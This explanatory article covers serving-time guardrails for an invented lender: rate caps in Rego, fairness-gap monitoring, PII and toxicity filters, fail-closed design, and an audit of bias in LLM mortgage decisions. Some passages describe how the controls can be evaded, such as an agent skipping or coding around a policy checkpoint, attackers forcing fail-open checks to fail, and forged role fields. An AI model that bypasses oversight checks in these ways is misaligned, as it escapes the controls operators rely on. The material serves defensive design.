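# Hard constraints, fairness thresholds and safety filters as code in model-serving layers

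## What a serving layer is and which rules can be placed in it

A serving layer is the software between a trained model and its users. It receives requests, runs the model and returns the results. Because every result passes through it, an organisation can also use it to apply rules, such as capping a number, holding back a reply or sending a case to a member of staff. A rule that the layer applies to live requests or outputs is a serving-time check, which excludes written codes of conduct and audits done months later. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) calls much the same thing a "runtime guardrail", a mechanism that can allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action at the moment of execution.

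Engineers often use "policy as code" for such rules. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) defines the term as machine-readable policies that people can version, test and enforce by computer.

Consider an invented lender that runs two models. A loan-pricing model reads an application and returns a decision, approve or decline, with an annual interest rate for each approval. A chat assistant, which runs on a large language model, answers customers' questions. The lender has adopted three policies:

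- No borrower under 25 pays an interest rate above 18%.
- The approval rates of demographic groups, such as women and men, differ by no more than 5 percentage points.
- No chat reply contains personally identifiable information (PII) or toxic language.

The policies differ a good deal in what a program must inspect to apply them, so the lender can promise to keep some more firmly than others.

### One request, from arrival to delivery

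A 22-year-old applies for a $6,000 loan. The serving layer checks that the required fields hold usable values, adds the applicant's credit history and sends the record to the pricing model, which returns "approve" and a rate of 21.4%. Before delivering the offer, the layer sends the rate and the record to a policy engine, a program that checks a request against a set of rules and returns a verdict. One rule caps the rate at 18% for applicants under 25, so the verdict is to change the rate. The layer writes 18% into the offer at the enforcement point, which every output must pass through, then delivers the offer and logs both rates.

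A chat message takes the same route. The layer can check the customer's question before the model runs and the drafted reply afterwards. The second check matters because a cleverly worded question may pass the first and steer the model. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes the output check as the final enforcement point, able to block a bad reply even when an attack has already influenced the system. In that design the checker is a language model, so each reply requires a second model run.

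*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares four suppliers and finds that they put the check in different places. Amazon sells a configurable filtering layer. Anthropic enforces its own usage policy on its own servers and returns a refusal as a signal that the customer's software can read. Google lets customers choose among five blocking thresholds for each of four categories of harm, and adds filters that customers cannot configure, including one for personally identifiable information (PII). OpenAI offers a separate moderation service, which the customer's software calls before or after generating text. With a separate service, the lender's own code has to enforce the check, so the check does not run if a programmer leaves out the call.

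### Why not settle the matter in training, or before release?

The lender could retrain the pricing model with a penalty for every rate above 18% that it proposes to a young borrower. The model would then propose such rates less often, but it could still propose 18.3% for an unusual application.

The lender may not be able to retrain the chat assistant. Ansari points out that the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it, and a lender that rents a language model cannot change its internals. On Ansari's analysis, fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can also remove safeguards inside a model, while controls on the platform that runs it can survive. But these outside controls leave the model unchanged. It will output 21.4% for the next 22-year-old too, so the lender has to keep the check running for as long as it uses the model.

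Review before release can catch a fault before it harms anyone. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of such controls and found a common pattern, the promotion gate, in which an automated pipeline blocks a new model version unless its test results and documentation satisfy the written policy. But a review covers only the data available at the time. Suppose a lender's tests in March find a gap of 3 points between women's and men's approval rates. In the summer a new advertising partner brings in a different mix of applicants, and by September the gap is 7 points, though nobody has changed the model. Ordinary system monitoring would miss this because, as Nirujan and colleagues note, a model can go wrong when its incoming data shift, even while processor and memory readings stay normal. They conclude that checks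 before deployment are not enough to establish trust in such a system.

Their review is less encouraging about how well the runtime alternatives work. Many of the studies propose architectures or prototypes, and few follow a system through long use in production. One study in the review examined 85 open-source projects that use libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers logged training metrics and system performance but rarely fairness measures or results by subgroup, so a lender with similar logs could not calculate its approval gap.

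### One decision, a population of decisions, a piece of text

A program can check the rate cap for each decision by comparing the applicant's age with 25 and the proposed rate with 18, without looking at any other application. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, give a similar example from payments. An AI agent requests a $2.3 million payment to an unapproved country, when the limit on a single transaction is $500,000. The policy engine finds three violations (the amount, the destination and the agent's lack of authority), rejects the payment, logs the attempt and escalates it.

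A rule of this form is a hard constraint, a condition that every output must satisfy, whatever the model predicts. The lender can guarantee this if the facts in the record are right and every offer passes through the enforcement point. If a typing error changes a borrower's age from 24 to 42, the check will run correctly but won't protect that borrower.

The limit on the approval gap can only be checked across many decisions. It compares groups that differ in a protected attribute, a personal characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Sex is a protected attribute, and so is age, which means the rate cap itself treats people differently by a protected attribute. Suppose the lender decides on 500 women and 500 men and approves 275 of the women and 310 of the men. The approval rates are 55% and 62%, and the 7-point gap breaks the policy. Each of the 415 refusals may be defensible,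 and none breaks the policy by itself, so a program that examined them one at a time would find nothing to block.

Computer scientists drew this line for security rules long before anyone applied it to lending. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that a program can enforce a policy by watching a system run only if each execution, or run of the system, can satisfy the policy on its own. Access control meets this condition because each operation either matches the user's rights or does not. In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider developed a theory of the policies that don't meet it. One example is a limit on the mean response time across all executions, since whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how slow the others were. If each loan application counts as one execution, a limit on the approval gap is also a policy of this kind.

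The lender can get round this by treating its whole decision log as one long execution. "The gap so far is at most 5 points" then becomes a statement about a single record, and a program can update the gap after every decision. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) use a series of coin tosses as a simplified model to show that one stored number is enough to track the average of past outcomes exactly. But no monitor can determine where the average will settle in the long run without assumptions about how the process behaves. Their proof uses a process that produces only tails up to some step and only heads after it. However long the run of tails, the record cannot show whether the switch is still to come.

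The gap between groups' approval rates is also unreliable when it is measured on few decisions. With 20 applicants in each group, one extra approval moves a group's rate by 5 points, which is the lender's entire tolerance. Even with 500 in each group and a true approval rate of 60% in both, chance alone would produce a gap above 5 points about one time in ten. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that fairness between groups emerges over many decisions and can't be expected of a few. For that reason, the monitors described in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) report a range for the gap at a stated level of confidence, and the range narrows as decisions accumulate. In tests on a simulated bank, each update took less than a millisecond, so the delay comes from waiting for enough decisions.

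This affects where the software runs. The rate cap and the chat filter must finish before delivery, so they add to the time the customer waits. A gap monitor can run separately, using copies of the decisions. Nirujan and colleagues found several systems that separate monitoring from prediction, including a phishing detector that handled 2,300 requests a second with a delay of about 50 milliseconds each and detected shifts in its data within 18 seconds.

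The chat filter, like the rate cap, examines one output at a time, in this case a piece of text. The record of a loan offer has a field for the rate, but a chat reply has no field marked "PII", so a detector has to find it. The US standards institute NIST lists several official definitions of PII. One covers any information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or in combination with other information, which clearly includes a social security number. Another includes financial information that someone could link to an individual. Under that definition, the assistant would disclose PII whenever it told a customer her own balance, so the lender's policy has to state whose data the assistant must withhold, and from whom.

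Toxicity is even vaguer. Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, treats a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion, according to a description reproduced by the forum-software maker Discourse. A reply that called a late payer a deadbeat would count. Jigsaw trained the service on people's ratings of internet comments, so its scores reflect those raters' judgement, and other raters might have judged the same comments differently.

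Three numbers describe how well a detector works. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 replies, and 100 of them contain PII that the customer should not see. The detector flags 90 of those 100 replies and 99 harmless ones, for a total of 189.

- Recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches: 90 of 100, or 90%. The other ten replies reach customers.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are true cases: 90 of 189, or about 48%.
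- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector wrongly flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, more than half of the alarms are false, because harmless replies greatly outnumber those containing PII. The lender can enforce the detector's result with complete certainty, but it cannot be certain whether a reply contains PII, which is what the policy forbids. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about current guardrails in general, which "detect and mitigate, but rarely guarantee safety".

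### Where the idea came from

The rate cap has the oldest precedent. Lenders have long kept their credit policy in rule engines, programs that store if-then rules (such as "refer any loan above $50,000 to an underwriter") separately from the scoring formula. This lets credit staff change a limit without rewriting the software around it.

Text filters come from content moderation. Jigsaw launched Perspective API to help websites keep their comment sections civil. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman explained that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate the toxicity of their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026 with no help for migration, so anyone who built a live filter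 on it needs another detector by then.

Writing policies as code comes from computer security and cloud infrastructure, where engineers wanted to separate decisions about who may do what from the programs that carry out those actions. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) names two widely known tools for this: Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, and Cedar, a language for authorisation rules.

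Limits on gaps between groups were the last of these rules to reach live systems. In most research on algorithmic fairness, researchers measure and correct a fixed decision-maker once, before deployment. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) identifies only one earlier work that enforces fairness while a system is running.

### Catapang's gates in build, deployment and serving

In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) proposes ethical checks at every stage of a model's life, from data collection through training and deployment to live monitoring. Each stage has three gates. A metric gate compares measured quantities with thresholds, a governance gate checks for legal and procedural requirements such as consent records or a human sign-off, and an eco gate checks carbon and water use against a budget. Each gate receives measurements from the pipeline and returns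 a signed decision (pass, block or throttle) with the measured value, the threshold and the rule behind it. During the build, a block stops a new model version from moving forward. Once a model is in use, a breach can cause the system to roll back to an earlier version or slow traffic.

Catapang's examples show how much depends on the exact wording of a threshold. In one, a support chatbot recommends a refund to 65% of one group and 55% of another. Catapang treats the difference of 0.10 as a breach of a "> 0.1" limit, but a program that applied the rule as written would allow it. Changing the rule to "at least 0.1" would not help, because 0.65 minus 0.55 comes out slightly below 0.1 in standard double-precision arithmetic.

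Another example requires a mean toxicity score below 0.05 on a set of hostile test prompts. This limits only the average across replies, so it is much weaker than the lender's ban on toxic language in any reply. If 50 of 1,000 replies scored 0.9 and the rest scored zero, the mean would be 0.045 and the model would pass the gate.

Nobody yet knows how well the gates work, because Catapang presents a design and a test protocol without results. The protocol sets out in advance how to measure two error rates, the share of safe items that a gate blocks and the share of risky items that it passes. Two reviewers who do not see the gate's decisions are to label each item safe or risky, covering 150 changes made before release and 40 incidents from live operation. Forty incidents are too few for a precise estimate. If all of them were risky and the gates missed four, the true miss rate could plausibly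 be anywhere from 3% to 24%. Catapang concedes that an organisation could set its thresholds so loosely that the gates hardly ever block anything. To limit this, Catapang proposes requiring written reasons and an independent review for each threshold, but accepts that the risk remains, especially where adoption is voluntary.

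## From a written policy to a check that runs on every request

The lender's rate cap is one sentence long: no borrower under 25 pays an interest rate above 18%. Before turning it into code, a programmer would have to define almost every word more precisely.

### Settling the words and naming the fields

A 23-year-old may apply with a 50-year-old parent, and the sentence does not define "borrower" for joint loans. "Under 25" could refer to age on the day of the application, on the day of the offer or for as long as the loan runs. "Pays" might include the penalty rate after a missed instalment. The definition of "interest rate" matters most. On a one-year loan of $6,000 at 18%, a $180 fee deducted at the start raises the annual cost to about 24% once the fee counts as interest. A lender could keep the contract rate within the cap and still charge young borrowers far more than 18%.

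The lender's credit committee specifies in writing how the rate cap applies, because a programmer who guessed would be making credit policy. The cap applies if anyone on the application is under 25 on the day of the offer. It covers the annual rate in the contract, and the committee accepts that it does not cover fees. A rate of exactly 18% is allowed.

The rule then needs two numbers from each record, the age of the youngest borrower and the proposed rate. The lender calculates the age from the date of birth confirmed by its identity check, because applicants can mistype or invent the one on the form. Databricks' *Custom guardrail examples*, the documentation for a product that checks traffic to AI models, warns of a similar problem. One sample rule admits only requests that carry the tag of an approved project, but the caller writes the tag, so the rule cannot establish that the caller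 may spend that project's money.

Units need the same care. If the pricing model returns 21.4% as 0.214, a program that compares it with 18 will pass every offer.

### The rule and its tests

Here is the cap in the style of Rego, the rule language for the policy engine Open Policy Agent. A Rego rule assigns a value to a name if every condition between its braces holds.

```rego
package loans.rate_cap

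age_limit := 25
cap := 18

default verdict := "refer"

verdict := "allow" if {
    valid_record
    not over_cap
}

verdict := "change" if {
    valid_record
    over_cap
}

valid_record if {
    is_number(input.youngest_age)
    is_number(input.rate_percent)
    input.rate_percent >= 1
}

over_cap if {
    input.youngest_age < age_limit
    input.rate_percent > cap
}
```

For the 22-year-old with a proposed rate of 21.4%, the record is valid and the rate is over the cap, so the verdict is "change". The serving layer reads `cap` from the same reply and writes 18% into the offer. The 18% figure is therefore stored in only one place, and the credit committee can update it without modifying the serving layer.

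The `default` line determines what happens when a rule produces no result because a field is missing. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, an expression that refers to a missing value is undefined, which is neither true nor false. If the lender had written only the rule "deny if the age is under 25 and the rate is over 18", an application with no age would produce no result, and a serving layer that treated the absence of a denial as permission would deliver 21.4%. With the default, the application goes to a member of staff. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* also uses a default to refuse access when a field is missing. In Databricks' product, a comparison with a missing field leads to a denial rather than an undefined result, so the same rule can have different effects in the two products.

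The checks in `valid_record` catch two less obvious errors. Rego ranks any text above any number, so an age stored as the text "22" would not count as below 25. A rate under 1 probably means someone sent a fraction instead of a percentage.

The tests are rules too. Each one supplies an invented record and states the verdict that should come back.

```rego
package loans.rate_cap_test

import data.loans.rate_cap

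test_young_over_cap if {
    rate_cap.verdict == "change" with input as {"youngest_age": 22, "rate_percent": 21.4}
}

test_exactly_at_cap if {
    rate_cap.verdict == "allow" with input as {"youngest_age": 24, "rate_percent": 18}
}

test_age_25 if {
    rate_cap.verdict == "allow" with input as {"youngest_age": 25, "rate_percent": 21.4}
}

test_missing_age if {
    rate_cap.verdict == "refer" with input as {"rate_percent": 21.4}
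}

test_fraction if {
    rate_cap.verdict == "refer" with input as {"youngest_age": 22, "rate_percent": 0.214}
}
```

The command `opa test` runs every rule whose name begins with `test_`. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing*, if a misspelled name means that no test runs, the command still reports success unless the user adds an option that makes it fail. The tool can also list the lines of a policy that no test has reached, but even full coverage can miss errors. Tests with applicants aged 22 and 40 could reach every line of the cap without catching a mistake that applied it to people aged exactly 25. The third test above is there to catch that mistake.

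### A trial without effect

Passing tests show that the rule handles the records its programmer imagined. To see how it handles other records, the lender runs the rule on live traffic and logs its decisions without acting on them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends this "flag-only" stage for every new policy, and Databricks offers it as a setting called Log mode.

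Suppose that the rule checks 4,000 offers in two weeks. It would have changed 140 and referred 35 to staff. The credit committee expected the 140 changes, but the 35 referrals all came from one partner website that never passes on a date of birth. If the lender had enforced the rule from the first day, those 35 people would have waited for a member of staff because of a fault in a data feed.

Later policy changes can go through a similar comparison. *VeriWeave Govern* describes running the old and new versions of a policy on the same stored cases and listing every case whose verdict differs. Reviewers can then see which people a change affects as well as which lines of code it alters.

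Customers still receive the uncapped offers during a trial of this kind, so the lender cannot learn from it how many more young applicants would accept at 18%, or how those loans would affect its returns.

### Engine, enforcement point and verdict

Once the lender turns enforcement on, the policy engine makes the decision and the enforcement point carries it out. Open Policy Agent receives structured data from the calling software and returns a decision, which that software must then carry out. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) trace this separation to XACML, a 2005 standard for writing access rules outside the applications they govern.

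The separation lets one engine serve both the pricing model and the chat assistant. But the engine can't enforce its verdicts. If the calling code requests a verdict and then ignores it, customers will receive offers at 21.4% even though the engine's verdicts are correct. The lender therefore needs a second kind of test, which sends a whole application through the serving layer and checks the resulting offer.

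Databricks' rules return a verdict of ALLOW, DENY or ASK, where ASK holds an action until a person approves it. Kaptein and colleagues use pass, steer and block, and steering can mean adding a hint to the model's instructions or requesting approval. Neither set has an exact equivalent of "change", the verdict the rate cap needs. Raghav and colleagues propose a more general form in which each verdict comes with obligations, which are further actions the enforcement point must perform. The cap's verdict could then be "allow, provided that the rate becomes 18% and the log keeps the original".

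### When several rules apply

A loan application can match several rules at once. One may allow it, another may require a second signature, and a third may forbid lending to anyone on a sanctions list. *VeriWeave Govern* resolves such conflicts with a fixed ranking in which deny overrides review and review overrides allow, regardless of the order of the rules in the file. In its benchmark of 60,000 synthetic cases, the system wrongly returned "allow" in 21% of all cases when denials lost their priority. The benchmark's answer key assumes the same ranking, so this figure mainly reflects how often the synthetic cases contained conflicts. Still, without a fixed ranking, reordering the rules in a file could change who gets a loan.

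Rules that change an output also have to run before any calculation that uses it. If the serving layer works out the monthly payment before it applies the cap, the 22-year-old's one-year contract will show 18% interest but a payment of $560 instead of $550.

Some engines return a score instead of a yes or no. Kaptein and colleagues have each policy *j* return a probability *p*ⱼ that an action violates it, and combine them into the probability that the action violates at least one:

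*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If ten policies each return 0.1, *v* is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. An engine that blocks everything above 0.5 would block this action, although no single policy's score put the probability of a violation above 10%. The formula also treats the policies as independent, but ten policies that all react to the same word in a message are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of policies can block useful work in this way. They also acknowledge that the scores are not yet calibrated against real violations in the product they describe, which comes from a company where at least two of them work. A rule as exact as the rate cap can return a plain yes or no, which avoids this problem.

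Their main argument concerns rules that depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the lender lets its assistant look up accounts and send email. Each action is allowed by itself, but if the assistant looks up another customer's account and then immediately emails an outside address, that may be a leak. To catch it, the engine has to keep a record of the look-up. Some products cannot do this. Databricks keeps no record between requests, and its documentation gives "once this agent reads sensitive data, block its other tools" as an example of a rule that its conversation checks cannot enforce.

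Speed also affects the order of the checks. In *VeriWeave Govern*'s trials, Open Policy Agent took about 2 milliseconds per decision and a large language model about 1.3 seconds, though the two ran on different equipment. It makes sense to run the fast, exact rules first and call a language model only for cases they don't settle. A slow check on tone can also run on copies of the replies after delivery, but Kaptein and colleagues stress that a check that runs after the event can raise an alarm but not prevent it.

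### Versions, logs and overrides

A year later the 22-year-old complains. To answer, the lender must know which version of the rule applied on the day of the decision and what data it used. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists what the engine can record for each decision, including a unique identifier, the policy revision, the input, the result and the time. With these, an auditor can rerun the old rule on the recorded input and check whether the result is the same.

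A lender should plan for three weaknesses in such a log. First, it contains the personal data it is meant to protect. The engine can erase chosen fields before it sends the log away, and it records which ones it erased, but an auditor cannot replay a decision that depends on age if the age was erased. For the rate cap, keeping the age in years and erasing the date of birth is a workable compromise. Second, if the lender limits the number of log entries per second, the engine discards entries above the limit. The gaps then fall in the busiest periods, which can skew approval rates calculated from the log. Third, the engine records only the verdict it returned, so the serving layer has to log the rate the customer received.

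Staff will sometimes want to depart from a rule. Open Policy Agent's examples include a spending limit of 1,000 with a table of exceptions that raises it to 10,000 for staff. Writing exceptions as data lets each one carry a name, a reason and an end date. The lender must still decide which rules allow exceptions. Its loan officers may resolve a referral by, for example, confirming a missing date of birth, but they may not raise a young borrower's rate above 18%, because that cap is a hard constraint. The right to override must also depend on a verified login, not on a field in the request such as "role: supervisor", which anyone able to edit the request could add.

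### When the check itself cannot run

When a policy engine crashes, the network drops or a detector times out, a fail-closed check withholds the output and a fail-open check lets it through. Kaptein and colleagues regard fail-closed as the only acceptable default where regulation requires a guarantee, and they count a timeout as a block. Databricks' policies also fail closed.

This reduces availability. An engine that is down 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and the lender makes no offers during those minutes. If a request must pass three separate services that are each down that often, and they fail at different times, the total rises to more than two hours a month.

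The rate cap can fail closed without blocking offers. If the serving layer cannot get a verdict from the engine, it can fall back to a safe value by capping every offer at 18%, whatever the borrower's age. Customers still get an answer that complies with the policy, but the lender loses some interest from older borrowers until the engine recovers. The only safe fallback for a chat reply is a stock sentence asking the customer to try again, so the assistant should send that when the personal-data filter stops working.

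The monitor for the approval gap, by contrast, runs on copies of the decisions, so the lender can keep deciding applications while someone repairs it. An hour without it changes the measured gap very little. But its failure must not go unnoticed, and a dashboard that shows last week's gap of 3 points looks the same whether or not the monitor is running.

Failing open also lets an attacker bypass the filter by deliberately making the check fail. In Databricks' product, a very long conversation can exceed what the checking model can read, in which case the check fails and the product denies the request. A fail-open system would let the same conversation through unchecked.

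The default line in the Rego rule doesn't cover all of this, because if the policy file fails to load, the default doesn't load either. The enforcement point therefore has to treat any reply other than an explicit "allow" or "change" as a failure.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not enforcement

When a language model makes or drafts the decision, the lender could skip all this machinery and write the policy into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each request.

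Kaptein and colleagues explain that such an instruction only makes violations less likely. A model told never to reveal account numbers reveals them less often, but when it does, nothing stops them from reaching the customer. They also distinguish voluntary compliance, where the model itself calls the policy engine and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where the system's design sends every action through the engine. A chat assistant with the instruction "run the privacy filter before you answer" complies voluntarily, while a serving layer that passes each draft to the filter enforces the rule whatever the assistant does.

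The distinction can be hard to apply to a real product. Kaptein and colleagues say agents call their product before each step, which counts as enforcement only if the agent cannot skip the call. They concede that an agent able to write and run its own code might bypass the checkpoint. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it does not measure how badly instructions fail.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured it for mortgage lending in *Hidden in the Reasons*, an audit of language models. They took 8,373 home-loan applications that US lenders had denied, all from neighbourhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, in five states. For each, they made a second version with the same applicant income, loan and debts, changing only the neighbourhood's minority share and its income relative to the surrounding metropolitan area. They took both figures from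 a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Neither version mentioned the applicant's race.

Four small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, then approved or denied every version and chose reasons for each denial from the nine official codes. Each model did this once with no added instruction and once with each of three anti-bias instructions. The mildest instruction required fair and unbiased decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The most explicit stated that neighbourhood characteristics must not influence the model's decision or its reasons. The third gave the model the role of a fair-lending examiner and described any such influence as illegal. The audit covered 267,936 decisions in total.

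With no added instruction, three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications with a Hispanic neighbourhood and 34.0% of the same applications with a White one. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points, over 15 combinations of state and group.

| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Cast as a fair-lending examiner |
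|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near zero | 1.8 |

In the best result in the table, the gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 points, so almost half of it remained after an instruction to ignore its cause. The same instruction slightly widened Qwen's gap, and the mild instruction widened it more, from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

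The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. Under all three instructions, Llama-3.1-8B began to cite credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the application contained no credit history. Without an added instruction, the models gave the vague code "Other" significantly more often to the minority version in 20 of 60 combinations of model, state and group, and this rose to 35 under the mild instruction. Agarwal and colleagues point out that "Other" gives a denied applicant nothing to correct or dispute.

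It is uncertain how far these figures apply to a lender's own system. Agarwal and colleagues tested only small models, not the larger ones that lenders are more likely to use. They put every prompt in a format that most of the models were not trained on, which may have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular. The applications also lacked credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would have with a full file. A stronger model might well follow the explicit instruction more closely, but the lender would still have to measure how closely, and repeat the test after every change of model.

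The serving layer could instead enforce the policy by deleting the two neighbourhood fields before the model runs. In this experiment the gap would then be exactly zero, because the two versions would be the same text and the models ran at a setting that returns the same output for the same input. With real applicants other gaps would remain, since incomes and debts also differ between neighbourhoods. But the lender could promise that the model did not use the two deleted fields, and no instruction in the audit came close to supporting that promise.

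### Translating policy text automatically

Turning the written rate cap into a check took a committee, a programmer and several tests. A large organisation has hundreds of similar policy sentences, and researchers have tried using language models to turn them into rules.

*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that splits a policy document into passages and extracts each obligation into a fixed form: who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. The pipeline repairs faulty entries and removes duplicates. A language model then judges whether each rule is testable, meaning that an objective check could establish a pass or a failure, and identifies what evidence the check would need.

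| Document | Distinct rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33% | 0 rules |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, selected parts | 117 | 44% | 7 rules |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 86% | 31 rules |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75% | 7 rules |

The last column matters most for a serving layer, which has access to little besides requests and replies. Only 45 of the 385 rules (12%) can be checked with that evidence. Checking the other testable rules requires logs, configuration files, code repositories or signed statements. Most requirements in these documents concern how an organisation builds and documents its systems, which a filter on live traffic cannot verify.

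Datla and colleagues' claim that their rules are close to human work is partly fair for finding the right passages, but hard to sustain for content. The pipeline recovered between 55% (EU AI Act) and 76% (HIPAA) of the passages in which human annotators had found rules. On a scale from 0 to 1, the extracted fields scored between 0.24 and 0.30 for similarity to the human versions. Some of the gap comes from the task itself, because the annotators also differed from one another, especially over whom a rule binds. Models are also improving. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini scored 0.39 and the older GPT-4o-mini scored 0.29.

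The pipeline repeatedly softened or dropped qualifiers, attached rules to the wrong party, lost exceptions nested inside other exceptions, and blurred the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". These errors would matter in a loan contract. A rate cap that lost the words "under 25" would still be a well-formed rule and run.

Imperfect rules can still reduce harm. Datla and colleagues attached three rules from the HIPAA text to an assistant and sent it 60 prompts. Another language model, acting as judge, found violations in 34% of replies without the rules and 5% with them. On prompts that disguised a forbidden request, the rate fell from 58% to 8%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 prompts of each kind, and the three rules suited this sort of check.

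Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, worked from companies' internal design documents and left the rules in English. Their system extracts the security requirements and puts them, with examples, in a prompt for a second language model, which classifies each input and output as permitted or not. Because this model is separate from the assistant it checks, the system can enforce its verdicts, unlike an instruction in the assistant's own prompt. The weak points are extraction and classification. The best of the four models they report on, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the requirements that security engineers had identified for a human-resources assistant and 19% for a security-operations assistant. With prompts that the engineers had reviewed, GPT-4o classified 68% to 73% of test items correctly, on sets of 100.

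Kholkar and Ahuja think this level of accuracy is useful for a first line of defence that passes doubtful cases to people. Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones would probably score higher. Missed requirements are still the more serious fault, because a reviewer can correct a bad rule in a draft policy more easily than notice a missing one. A model's draft can save the lender typing, but someone has to check it line by line against the original document.

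### Can anyone code the word "fair"?

Some policy language seems hard to turn into a coded check. "Treat applicants fairly" contains no number or data field. People expect "fairly" to cover situations that nobody has foreseen, but a coded rule covers only what its writer thought of. Once a number is set, staff may also aim for it and stop asking whether the outcome is fair.

*VeriWeave Govern* supplies some evidence for this worry. Two people judged 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, and three rule engines running equivalent policies each matched their decisions on 80%. In all 30 remaining cases, the engines sent to review something that both people would have allowed. A general language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the two people on 97%, so the coded rules lost some of the judgement that the people and the language model applied. The two people agreed on every case, which suggests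 that the set contained few contested ones. How coded rules compare with judgement on disputed questions of fairness remains untested.

If the code doesn't define "fair", the choice of definition falls to the underwriter or model that decides each application. Suppose 60% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants would repay, and the lender could tell exactly who. If it approves only those people, every applicant who would repay gets a loan, but the approval rates differ by 10 points. Reasonable people will disagree about whether that is fair. An underwriter told to "be fair" settles the question privately, and perhaps differently from one day to the next. A language model given the same instruction settles it too, and in the mortgage audit, Qwen's decisions showed a wider gap when the prompt told it to be fair and unbiased. A threshold of 5 percentage points may be the wrong standard,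 but a customer, a regulator or a new member of the credit committee can read it and argue against it.

That reply is strong only when the person choosing has the authority to choose. If a programmer picks 5 points because a code library suggests it, or a translation model turns "should" into "shall", the choice is recorded but nobody with that authority has made it. The lender can also write an exact rule for only the part of a vague word it has agreed on, such as the limit on the approval gap, and a second rule that refers unusual refusals to a loan officer. The committee can then see from the officer's written reasons where its definition falls short.

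## Capping the interest rate offered to young borrowers

Replacing the 22-year-old's 21.4% interest rate with 18% makes the offer comply with the policy. But the pricing model approved the loan based on the higher rate, so the lender has to decide what to do about loans that are unprofitable at 18%.

### Four ways to enforce the limit

The simplest method, which programmers call clipping, replaces any value above a limit with the limit. It needs one line of code and gives the customer an immediate answer, but it lowers the rate without changing the approval, even if the model would have declined the same person at 18%.

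The lender could instead satisfy the policy by declining every applicant under 25 whose proposed rate is above 18%. Refusing everyone under 25 would also satisfy it, because the policy limits the rate young borrowers pay but does not guarantee them a loan. A lender that declines applicants to meet the cap should also count how many young applicants it turns away.

A third method is to refer the case to a loan officer. The cap also applies to the officer, so the wait is only worthwhile if the officer can change something else, for example by finding a guarantor or obtaining proof of income that lowers the estimated risk.

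The fourth method is to search for another offer that the policy permits, such as a smaller loan or one with a guarantor. The serving layer sends several versions of the loan to the pricing model and keeps those that the lender can afford to make at 18% or less. To do that, it needs each version's break-even rate.

### The break-even rate

Suppose the lender lends $1 for a year and the borrower repays it in one sum at the end. The money costs the lender *f*, so it needs 1 + *f* back on average. With probability 1 − *p* the borrower repays the principal and interest, 1 + *r*. With probability *p* the borrower defaults, and the lender loses a share *L* of the principal and recovers 1 − *L*. The lender breaks even when its expected receipts equal its costs:

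(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) + *p*(1 − *L*) = 1 + *f*

Solving for *r* gives the break-even rate:

*r* = (*f* + *pL*) / (1 − *p*)

The numerator is the cost of funds plus the expected loss of principal. It is divided by 1 − *p* because only borrowers who don't default pay interest, and that interest has to cover the cost of everyone's loans.

If a lender's cost of funds is 5% and it loses 60% of the principal on each default, its break-even rate is 0.11 / 0.9, or 12.2%, for an applicant with a 10% chance of default. For an applicant with a 20% chance, the rate is 0.17 / 0.8, or 21.25%.

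The same equation gives the highest default probability that a cap *c* can support:

*p* = (*c* − *f*) / (*c* + *L*)

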